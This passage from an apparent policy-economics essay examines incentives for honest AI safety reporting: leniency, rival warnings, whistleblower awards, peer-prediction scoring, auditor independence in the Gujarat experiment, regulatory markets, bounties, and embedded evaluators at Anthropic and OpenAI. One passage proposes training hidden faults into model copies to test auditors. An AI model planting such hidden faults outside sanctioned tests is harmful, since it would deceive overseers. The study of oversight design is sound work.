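A second difficulty is that leniency works largely by making cartel members afraid of each other. Suppose two companies have ended a cartel, and the authority has a 10% chance of discovering it unaided. Each faces a fine of $240 million. If one company confesses, it pays nothing and the other pays in full. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first and paying nothing. The table gives one company's expected fine in millions of dollars.

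| | Other company stays silent | Other company confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 24 | 240 |
| Confesses | 0 | 120 |

In this prisoners' dilemma, confessing is better whatever the other company does, so both confess and expect to pay 120, though they would have paid only 24 on average had both stayed silent. *Self-reporting in optimal law enforcement when there are criminal teams* (2004) finds that such a dilemma can produce the maximum deterrence at almost no cost if the offenders do not cooperate. Landeo and Spier, who extend Kaplow and Shavell's analysis to groups, find that leniency based on the order of confessions can achieve the best level of deterrence at no enforcement cost if the harm is not too large.

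An AI developer that hides a bad test result on its own has no partner who might confess first. Its expected penalty for staying silent is $24 million, so it will pay no more than that to confess. To raise the expected penalty to $120 million, the regulator would have to increase the detection rate to 50% or the fine to $1.2 billion.

Powers, speaking as a US Justice Department official, said a leniency programme rests on severe sanctions, fear of detection and predictable enforcement. The American AI laws lack severe sanctions. They impose small fines and, unlike US cartel law, no prison terms for executives.

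An employee who took part in a misreport is the closest thing a developer has to an accomplice. A regulator could offer leniency to whichever comes forward first, the company or the employee. But schemes for employees who report are rare, and Angelucci and Han note that when companies confess, existing schemes often also protect the employees involved, which gives those employees less reason to come forward first.

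### Warnings that inform a rival

A developer that has broken no rule can still have valuable information to disclose. If its model can find serious flaws in widely used software, a warning would let others fix them before an attacker exploits them. But a rival may infer from the warning that the developer has a more advanced model, and speed up its own research. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem.

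In the model, a developer finds hard evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish a warning. Its rival cannot see whether the developer is advanced or less advanced. The warning proves that the danger is real but doesn't directly reveal how advanced the developer is. The rival then either keeps to its planned schedule or accelerates. This example uses invented values, with all amounts in the same unit of money.

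| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Chance that a developer with a dangerous finding is advanced | 0.6 |
| *u* | Chance that the sender is advanced at which accelerating just pays for the rival | 0.5 |
| *K_H* | Loss to an advanced developer if the rival accelerates | 3 |
| *K_L* | Loss to a less advanced developer if the rival accelerates | 1 |
| *C* | Highest cost of preparing a warning, with costs spread evenly from 0 to *C* | 10 |
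| *b* | Developer's return from warning, including any reward | 2 or 4 |
| *x* | Chance that the rival accelerates after a warning | To be found |

A developer issues a warning if the return exceeds the cost of preparing the warning plus the expected loss from acceleration. The share of advanced developers that warn is therefore (*b* − 3*x*)/10, and the share of less advanced ones is (*b* − *x*)/10. Advanced developers warn less often because they have a more valuable lead to lose.

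The rival cannot settle on a fixed response. Suppose *b* is 2 and the rival always accelerates. Advanced developers would lose 3 by warning and gain only 2, so they would all stay silent. Every warning would then come from a less advanced developer, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. If the rival never accelerated, both types would warn equally often and 60% of warnings would come from advanced developers, so the rival would gain by accelerating.

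In equilibrium, the rival accelerates just often enough to make exactly half of the warnings come from advanced developers:

0.6(*b* − 3*x*) = 0.4(*b* − *x*), which gives *x* = *b*/7.

| Return from warning, *b* | Advanced developers that warn | Less advanced developers that warn | Chance of acceleration after a warning | Dangerous findings that lead to acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.4% | 17.1% | 0.29 | 3.9% |
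| 4 | 22.9% | 34.3% | 0.57 | 15.7% |

Doubling the return doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one leads the rival to accelerate, so acceleration becomes four times as common. The mix of senders does not change, so a regulator that examined only the published warnings would see more of them but no other cause for concern.

### When a reward for warnings reduces accidents

Suppose a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points, because others act on it, and acceleration raises the chance by 4 points. The developer would lose 25 in an accident, so the 2-point reduction is worth 0.5 to it. The regulator can add a subsidy to this private benefit.

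| Subsidy | Total return, *b* | Dangerous findings that lead to a warning | Chance of acceleration after a warning | Change in accident risk per dangerous finding (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 3.4% | 0.07 | −0.06 |
| 1.25 | 1.75 | 12.0% | 0.25 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 24.0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 27.4% | 0.57 | +0.08 |

A subsidy of 1.25 is best. It leads developers to disclose warnings they would otherwise have withheld, and the rival still accelerates only a quarter of the time. If the subsidy is above 3, the harm from additional races outweighs the benefit of the warnings.

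Ding shows that some subsidy lowers accident risk if the developer's own stake in avoiding an accident is small enough. A developer with a large stake may already have enough reason to warn, in which case any subsidy raises the risk. Without a subsidy, voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely in the model, because the developer's only gain from warning is lower accident risk and it would not issue a warning that it expected to increase that risk. This reasoning fails if the warning protects the developer's own customers while the race endangers other people.

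At the lowest return in the table, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns. The rival would take any warning as proof that the sender was advanced, and the rival would then certainly accelerate. Even a less advanced developer would lose more from that acceleration than the 0.5 it gained by warning. Ding argues that this equilibrium is fragile because a less advanced developer has more to gain from warning than an advanced one, so the rival should not assume that an unexpected warning comes from an advanced developer.

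### A confidential channel

The regulator can also let developers report dangers confidentially. Suppose a confidential report lowers accident risk by 1.5 points, compared with 2 for a public report, because it reaches fewer people who can act on it. If both kinds of report earn a subsidy of 3.5, a confidential report returns 3.875 and a public one returns 4.

An advanced developer now gives up only 0.125 by avoiding publicity, so it publishes only if 3*x* is at most 0.125. This lowers the chance of acceleration after a public warning from 57% to about 4%. About 39% of advanced developers report their findings, up from 23%, and roughly a third of their reports are confidential. Less advanced developers all report publicly, because acceleration harms them less. Accident risk falls by 0.69 points per dangerous finding, whereas the same subsidy raised it by 0.08 points with public warnings alone.

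Confidentiality matters even more when reporting is compulsory. If every developer had to publish its dangerous findings, 60% of the findings would come from advanced developers, and the rival would accelerate after each one. Accident risk would rise by 2 points per finding, but it would fall by 1.5 points if every developer had to report the findings confidentially instead.

These results assume the rival never learns of a confidential report. In practice, a rush to repair widely used software might alert the rival. The risk summaries that the state AI laws require are less likely to reveal a lead, because they come out with the model, when rivals can test it themselves.

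The model also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the developer's lead were too large to close, news of it could discourage the rival from racing, and advanced developers would have more reason to warn. The numbers here are invented, and there is little direct evidence of how AI companies respond to warnings. Ding discusses Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found serious software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its own cybersecurity programme, but it cannot be established from public records whether the warning changed its release schedule. OpenAI has said it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, but it was responding to news of progress rather than a safety warning.

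### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Employees often know what a company has left out of its reports. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined whistleblower cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, mostly middle-ranking employees or executives. Half reported the problem inside the organisation first, but at least 83% eventually went to someone outside it.

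Of the 30 people who came forward, between 57% and 67% faced retaliation, such as harassment or dismissal, and 43% to 57% had their careers harmed. These figures are ranges because some cases had missing information. Four people received death threats. Many had also doubted that anyone would act on what they reported.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have moral reasons for reporting, while money played a part in only 27% of the cases. Money may have been the sole motive for one of them, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Only four of the whistleblowers used a legal procedure that could have paid them, so these figures don't show that rewards are ineffective.

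Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so the sample consists of people who spoke up and became known for it. We can't use it to estimate how many others stayed silent or to determine what would have changed their minds. Only 13% sought anonymity, but this figure may be too low because whistleblowers who remain anonymous are less likely to become famous. Beri and Baker tried to account for this bias by looking for evidence about colleagues who knew of the wrongdoing and did not report it. They also cite a review of experiments in which financial rewards made people more likely to report. Results were mixed on whether money weakens moral motives.

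### Legal protection and percentage awards

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. AI developers may not retaliate against them for telling the authorities or managers about a violation of the law or a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. Other workers have to rely on general whistleblower law. In the EU, the AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act.

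SB 53 protects whistleblowers but does not pay them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, does both. Beri and Baker report that it awards whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions that result from their tips. They recommend a similar scheme for AI, perhaps with higher percentages because AI employees may be giving up very well-paid careers.

An award set as a percentage of a small fine is also small. Suppose an employee who submits a tip has a 50% chance of losing $2 million in future pay, for an expected loss of $1 million, and the tip has a 25% chance of leading to a fine. The table gives the possible awards in millions of dollars.

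| Fine | Award at 10% | Award at 30% | Average award at 30%, given a 25% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| 240 | 24 | 72 | 18 |

An employee who cared only about money would stay silent unless the fine was at least $13.3 million, far more than the American state laws allow for one violation.

Raising the percentage would not solve this. Beri and Baker warn that the award must stay below the fine, or the company and the employee could profit by colluding. If the fine were $1 million and the award $5 million, they could arrange a violation, report it and split the $4 million difference. Under California's law, even an award of almost the whole fine would therefore be worth less than $250,000 on average to the employee in the example.

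Protection is worth more to this employee. A law against retaliation that cut the chance of losing $2 million from 50% to 10% would save the employee $800,000 on average. Secure anonymous reporting could have a similar effect, although staying anonymous is harder when only five people at the company saw the test results.

### False tips

Tips help a regulator by raising the detection rate. In the audit example, the smallest fine that deters misreporting would fall from $1.2 billion to $240 million if tips raised the rate from 10% to 30%.

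Tips can also lead the regulator to punish honest developers. Suppose tips raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 20% as well. The minimum fine that deters misreporting is then 60/(0.30 − 0.20), or $600 million, but honest developers leave the market if the fine exceeds 80/0.20, or $400 million. No fine would work, even though the regulator would catch three times as many misreports as before.

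Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed, because a false tip that leads to an accurate audit wastes some of the auditor's time but does not make honesty less profitable. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and complaints and gave awards to 47 people. Critics quoted in the study say the SEC's whistleblower office is badly understaffed.

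Large awards tempt employees to make weak claims. An employee with nothing to lose would gain an average of $720,000 from a false tip that had a 1% chance of earning a $72 million award. A regulator could require original logs or messages before it paid, which would favour employees with real evidence. But it should still treat tips that lack such evidence as a reason to investigate, because a developer that expected its employees to copy logs might stop keeping them.

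### Paying rivals for correlated reports

Developers can also provide indirect evidence about one another, because a danger that one finds is more likely to appear in another's model if the two use similar training methods. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) show in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* how to use such correlation to reward honest reports that nobody can check. They credit the insight to earlier work, including papers by Crémer and McLean (1985, 1988), which showed that payments can generally extract private information when different people's information is correlated.

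Making a developer's payment depend on its rival's report gets around an obstacle from the discussion of menus, where developers with identical preferences all sent the same report. A developer that has found a danger has different expectations about its rival's report than a developer that found nothing, so the two value the payment options differently.

Suppose developers A and B privately run the same safety test on their own models. In 70 similar situations, both would find a danger in 4, only A in 6, only B in 6, and neither in 54. The chance that B has found a danger is therefore 40% if A has found one and 10% if A has not.

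In the method of Miller and colleagues, the regulator treats A's report as a forecast of B's. If A reports a danger, the regulator scores A as though it had predicted a 40% chance that B would report one too. If A reports no danger, the regulator scores it as though it had predicted a 10% chance. Paying A for agreeing with B would not work, because even after finding a danger, A would think that B had probably found nothing, and so would report no danger.

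A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring forecasts that gives the highest average score to an honest one. One such rule takes twice the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened, and subtracts the sum of the squares of all the forecast's probabilities. If both developers report a danger, A's score is 2 × 0.4 − (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.28. At $100 million per point, A's payments in millions of dollars are:

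| A's report | B reports danger | B reports no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 28 | 68 |
| No danger | −62 | 98 |

If A finds a danger, it expects 0.4 × 28 + 0.6 × 68 = 52 from reporting it and 34 from hiding it. If A finds nothing, it expects 82 from saying so and 64 from inventing a danger. A therefore does better by 18 in both cases if it is honest, as long as B is honest too. An honest developer receives about 78 on average. The regulator can recover this through a flat fee without changing anyone's incentives.

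But 18 would be too little if hiding the danger were worth 60 to A, as misreporting was in the audit example. The regulator would then have to multiply all the payments by at least 3.3. A could owe $207 million because of what B reported, and a small developer might be unable to pay that.

### Why two developers could defeat the scheme

Honest reporting is one equilibrium of this scheme, but so is both developers always reporting no danger. If B always reports no danger, A earns 98 by doing the same and 68 by reporting a danger, whatever its own test found. The same is true for B, so neither gains by changing. Their reports then contain no information, yet each developer earns 98, compared with an average of 78 when both are honest. They might not need to agree on this, since reporting no danger also lets them release their models.

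Even partial distrust of B can lead A to hide a danger. Reporting a danger pays A more than hiding it only if A thinks there is at least a 25% chance that B will report one. If A expects B to hide half of the dangers it finds, that chance falls from 40% to 20%, so A hides its own finding.

Two developers also cannot fund the scheme themselves. Miller and colleagues show that the payments can balance with at least three participants, because each can pay for a score that its own report does not affect. With only two, A would have to pay for B's score, which depends on A's report. In the example, a developer that found nothing would then lose 13 on average by reporting honestly and gain 117 by inventing a danger, because the false report would lower its rival's score.

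The regulator also has to know how strongly the developers' findings are correlated. A film-ratings website can estimate how strongly its users' ratings are correlated from millions of past ratings, but a regulator of the most advanced AI models would have only a few companies to learn from, and perhaps no earlier cases of the danger in question.

Miller and colleagues note that a scheme is easier to run if the organiser has independent information. If the regulator tested A's model itself and used the result instead of B's report, the two developers could no longer protect each other by both staying silent. A developer that had found a danger would expect the regulator's test to find it too, and the better the test, the more the developer would lose by hiding the danger.

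## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A regulator that tested every model itself would not have to rely on what developers said about themselves or each other. But governments struggle to hire enough experts for this, so they often leave the checking to private auditors. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor gains by writing a favourable report, and the regulator has to worry about the auditor's honesty as well as the developer's.

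### What an auditor stands to lose

Suppose an auditor discovers that a developer has misreported, and the developer's future business is worth $10 million to the auditor. If the auditor reports the finding, there is a 50% chance that the developer will take its business elsewhere, which costs the auditor $5 million on average. If the auditor hides the finding, there is a 10% chance that the regulator will find out and withdraw the auditor's licence, worth $30 million. That costs the auditor $3 million on average, so it does better by hiding the finding.

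An auditor would lose nothing by telling the truth if the regulator assigned auditors and the developer could not switch. If developers kept the choice, then to keep auditors honest, either the regulator would have to uncover at least one in six hidden findings or the licence would have to be worth at least $50 million.

Dishonest auditors also make fines less effective. If they suppress half of their adverse findings, the smallest fine that deters misreporting doubles, just as it does when the regulator halves the number of audits. If they suppress all of their adverse findings, no fine is large enough to deter misreporting.

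### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat to test whether different incentives make auditors more honest (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the regulator. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, and some reports cost as little as $200. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

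The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need an audit. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new scheme with four parts:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
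- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these plants so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems.

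Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke. The engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors had also placed a suspicious number of readings just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention:

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old system | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 73% | 39% |
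| According to the engineers | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new scheme cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported violations more often under the new scheme. This suggests that the scheme changed auditors' behaviour rather than attracting more honest firms.

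About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme than at the others. This difference partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The improvement came mainly from less water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so plants slightly above them had less reason to clean up. The regulator did use such penalties, cutting off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. Honest audits would probably have achieved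 much less if the regulator had ignored them.

### Which part of the scheme worked

Every plant in the new scheme got all the changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat visits, an auditor could accept the higher fee and also take a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. And random assignment would not help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

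Accuracy pay began a year after the rest of the scheme, so there is some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants in the scheme had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay started. This suggests that auditors became more honest, although something else might have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that repeat visits improve accuracy, because auditors working under the old system reported more accurately after the engineers had recently checked one of their plants.

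A government that copied only random assignment, or only the central fund, should therefore not expect an 80% fall in false reports.

### Why auditing AI is different

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year and hundreds of plants for them to audit, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. An auditor that offends one of these companies could lose a large part of its market. Random assignment would stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor, but the auditor's employees might still be lenient if they hope to work for a developer later.

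Repeat visits also require a second team as skilled as the first. Gujarat's engineering colleges could supply one because they already audited the state's most polluting plants. Few people outside the developers know how to test an advanced AI model, and many of those who do already work for the existing evaluators.

A bigger difficulty is that there is no agreed way to measure many of the dangers of AI, whereas two teams can measure smoke with the same equipment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, faced this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk that its models would automate AI research. Most of the tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. A regulator can't pay for accuracy if it doesn't know the right answer. If it paid two auditors for agreeing with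 each other, both might report finding nothing, like the two developers in the scheme for paying rivals.

The regulator could instead create cases where it already knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2012 proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could train a hidden fault into a copy of a model and see whether the auditor finds it. This would expose a lazy auditor, and a bonus for each fault found would give auditors a reason to look carefully. But it would test only for faults that somebody already knows how to create.

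### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes giving private companies a larger role than auditors have. Clark works for Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate. The government would decide what result it wants and license private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which one and could switch. The regulators would design their own tests and rules, and could fine developers that break them. The purpose is to attract investors and engineers to the business of inventing better ways to regulate AI.

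For example, the government might want high confidence that nobody can use a model to help make a biological weapon. A panel of experts would license companies whose methods of attacking models and looking for weaknesses were good enough to provide that confidence. Developers would then have to hire one of these companies by a certain date. The panel would keep checking the companies' work and could suspend or revoke their licences.

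Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency while the licence guarantees quality. But the regulators might compete on leniency instead. Suppose a strict regulator finds a dangerous fault 60% of the time and a lenient one finds it 10% of the time. If a finding would delay the launch and cost $50 million, a developer with a dangerous model expects to lose $30 million under the strict regulator and $5 million under the lenient one. It would pay up to $25 million more for the lenient regulator, and the strict one probably couldn't cut its fee enough to compete.

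If the lenient regulator earns that extra $25 million and its licence is worth $100 million, the government has to catch it at least a quarter of the time to make leniency unprofitable. If the regulator can earn the extra money from each of two developers before the government catches it, the chance of catching it has to be at least half. A developer with a safe model might prefer a strict regulator whose approval would impress customers, but the government most needs to check developers whose models are unsafe.

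Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help developers cheat, and they give two examples of what happens when governments neglect oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were shielded from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. The American aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, including the 737 MAX, and government inspectors had repeatedly reported that oversight was inadequate before the 737 MAX crashes.

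They expect private regulators to make oversight easier in some industries, because a government could watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Competing regulators might also expose each other's cheating. But they concede that a market with only two or three developers could not support enough competing regulators. For the most advanced AI models, there might be more regulators than developers, so watching the regulators instead would save the government little work.

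The government also needs its own information to judge whether a private regulator is doing its job. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) separately proposes a confidential national register of advanced models. Developers would have to tell the government how they had trained and tested each model and what they knew about its risks. Officials could compare these disclosures with the private regulators' reports, though the disclosures would also come from the developers.

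### Bounties and payments that can be withdrawn

A government could also pay private regulators by results, for example with a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how these bounties can fail to encourage good work.

In the model, a private regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods, which cost it 1. A good regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a poor one never does. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before deciding how safely to develop their AI. Safe development is slower, so a company that chooses it may lose the race to a less careful rival.

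Under the bounty, the government pays the regulator 1.2 if it catches unsafe companies. Under the alternative, which Bova and colleagues call a "vigilant" incentive, the government pays every regulator 1.2 and takes it back from any that miss unsafe behaviour. The table shows the regulator's profit.

| How companies behave | Bounty, good regulator | Bounty, poor regulator | Withdrawable payment, good regulator | Withdrawable payment, poor regulator |
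|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the last row, companies adapt to the regulator. If it spends 1 on good methods, they behave safely to avoid being caught, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses the 1. It would do better to spend nothing, but then the companies become unsafe again.

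The bounty in this table is too small even if companies never adapt, because a 60% chance of earning 1.2 is worth only 0.72. A bounty above 1.67 would fix that problem. But a regulator that works so well that it has no violators to catch earns nothing, however large the bounty is.

In the earlier game between a regulator and a developer, a bonus for catching misreports did reduce misreporting but could never eliminate it. The developer in that game had to guess whether an audit would happen, whereas companies in this model can see how good the regulator is and respond. Bounties might therefore work better if private regulators could hide how hard they were looking, but a developer will usually notice how many people its regulator sends and what they ask for.

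The withdrawable payment works better because it rewards the regulator for deterring companies as well as for catching them. When companies adapt, the good regulator keeps its 1.2 and makes a profit of 0.2, while the poor one has to return the money. If a poor regulator catches an unsafe company with probability *p*, the payment must exceed

1 / (1 − *p*²).

The probability is squared because a regulator responsible for two unsafe companies keeps the payment only if it catches both. If *p* is zero, any payment above 1 is enough. If *p* is 50%, the payment must exceed 1.33.

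The first row of the table shows why the scheme does not work perfectly. If companies become safe out of habit, a poor regulator earns 1.2 and a good one earns 0.2, so regulators stop investing. Companies may then notice and become unsafe again. In Bova and colleagues' simulations, some regulators therefore remained poor even when good ones would have benefited society.

The model also assumes that the government always finds out what the regulator missed. If it discovers only 20% of missed violations, a poor regulator usually keeps the money, and the payment has to be above 5 to make good methods worthwhile. The government could keep the payment at 1.2 if each regulator also put down a deposit of more than 3.8, which it would lose along with the payment. Few small nonprofits could afford a large deposit, and an auditor might refuse to take part if one missed danger could ruin it.

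Bova and colleagues compare this market with a government agency that always uses good methods. The agency prevents more unsafe behaviour, but it also slows companies down when the risk is too small to justify it. The market does better in their main comparison because private regulators stop investing when they can't change what companies do. This advantage matters less if an AI disaster would do great harm to outsiders, since unnecessary delay would do little harm by comparison.

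In the simulations, 50 regulators and 50 AI companies learn by imitating whoever is doing best. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that large AI companies may plan further ahead. They also leave bribery out of the model, although they warn that a developer could reward a regulator more for its approval than the government would pay for honesty. A bounty might tempt the regulator to invent violations.

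### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees much the same access as its own staff. It supplied their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

Anthropic chose these evaluators itself. It says that an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it for money or operations. METR is a nonprofit that raises donations, so it depends less on any developer's fees than Gujarat's auditors did on fees from the plants they audited. A consulting firm that hoped to sell other services to a developer would have more to lose from an unfavorable report. Duflo and colleagues note that American law restricts the other services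 that financial auditors may sell to the companies they audit.

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. Much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and outsiders could not check whether they would have agreed with METR's interpretation.

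Redactions mattered less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

METR has the right to disclose that Anthropic required redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. This limits how much a developer can gain by hiding bad news. Suppose 20% of the evidence in a report is embarrassing, and a developer redacts 80% of that evidence and 30% of the rest. Only about 7% of what remains is embarrassing, which would give far too favourable an impression to readers who did not know about the redactions. If they were told, they could work out that 40% of the missing evidence was embarrassing. But if the developer redacted everything, readers would learn nothing from what was missing and would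 have to rely on METR's judgement.

METR can publish a critical report, but it can't impose a penalty. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research, it found the original evidence insufficient. It later agreed with the conclusion based on newer evidence and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The review therefore had some effect, although METR sought no consequence beyond that revision.

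Access also lets an evaluator compare a company's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its private estimate, so it was not false like the readings in Gujarat. But "less than two" could mean 1.2 or 1.97, and only someone with access to the private report could tell readers which was closer.

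Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is neither independent enough nor large enough to hold Anthropic to account. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can take away METR's access whenever it likes. A bank can't dismiss the government supervisors placed inside it, although Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to them.

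The threat of losing access can influence an evaluator in the same way as the threat of losing fees. METR needs to see advanced models to do its work, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that own them. But METR published criticism of the February report in May, and Anthropic still gave it much wider access five months later. This one example can't show how Anthropic would react to a report that threatened a major launch.

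More access would not solve the measurement problem either. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests.

### OpenAI, the White House and Illinois

OpenAI made agreements in November 2026 with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication. A narrow scope could keep an assessor away from the most worrying evidence, and a delay could hold back a critical report until after the launch it concerns. An assessor that hopes for another agreement has a reason to accept a narrow scope and a delay.

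Having four assessors makes it easier for one to check another's work. But METR assesses both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the evaluations of the two companies are not entirely independent. Hadfield and Clark note that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI, an example of how hard it is to find experts with no connection to the companies they assess.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will share the main weakness of Gujarat's old system. The commitments are also voluntary, so a bad report would not in itself lead to a legal penalty. Minimum standards on internal controls are not due until a month after the auditor deadline,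 so the auditors may have to start work without an agreed standard.

Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. An audit could lead to a fine if it showed that the developer had broken its own safety framework. These fines are too small to give a developer much reason to pay for a lenient auditor, but the prospect of a delayed launch or a lawsuit might.

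If Illinois leaves developers to choose and pay their auditors, it could still adopt other parts of the Gujarat scheme. It could have a second team repeat a random share of each auditor's tests without warning, and publish how often the results differed. Illinois could go further by charging every large developer a levy, paying auditors from the proceeds and assigning them at random. With so few developers, the levy would have to be large enough to keep several expert teams in business even in years when they had little to audit.
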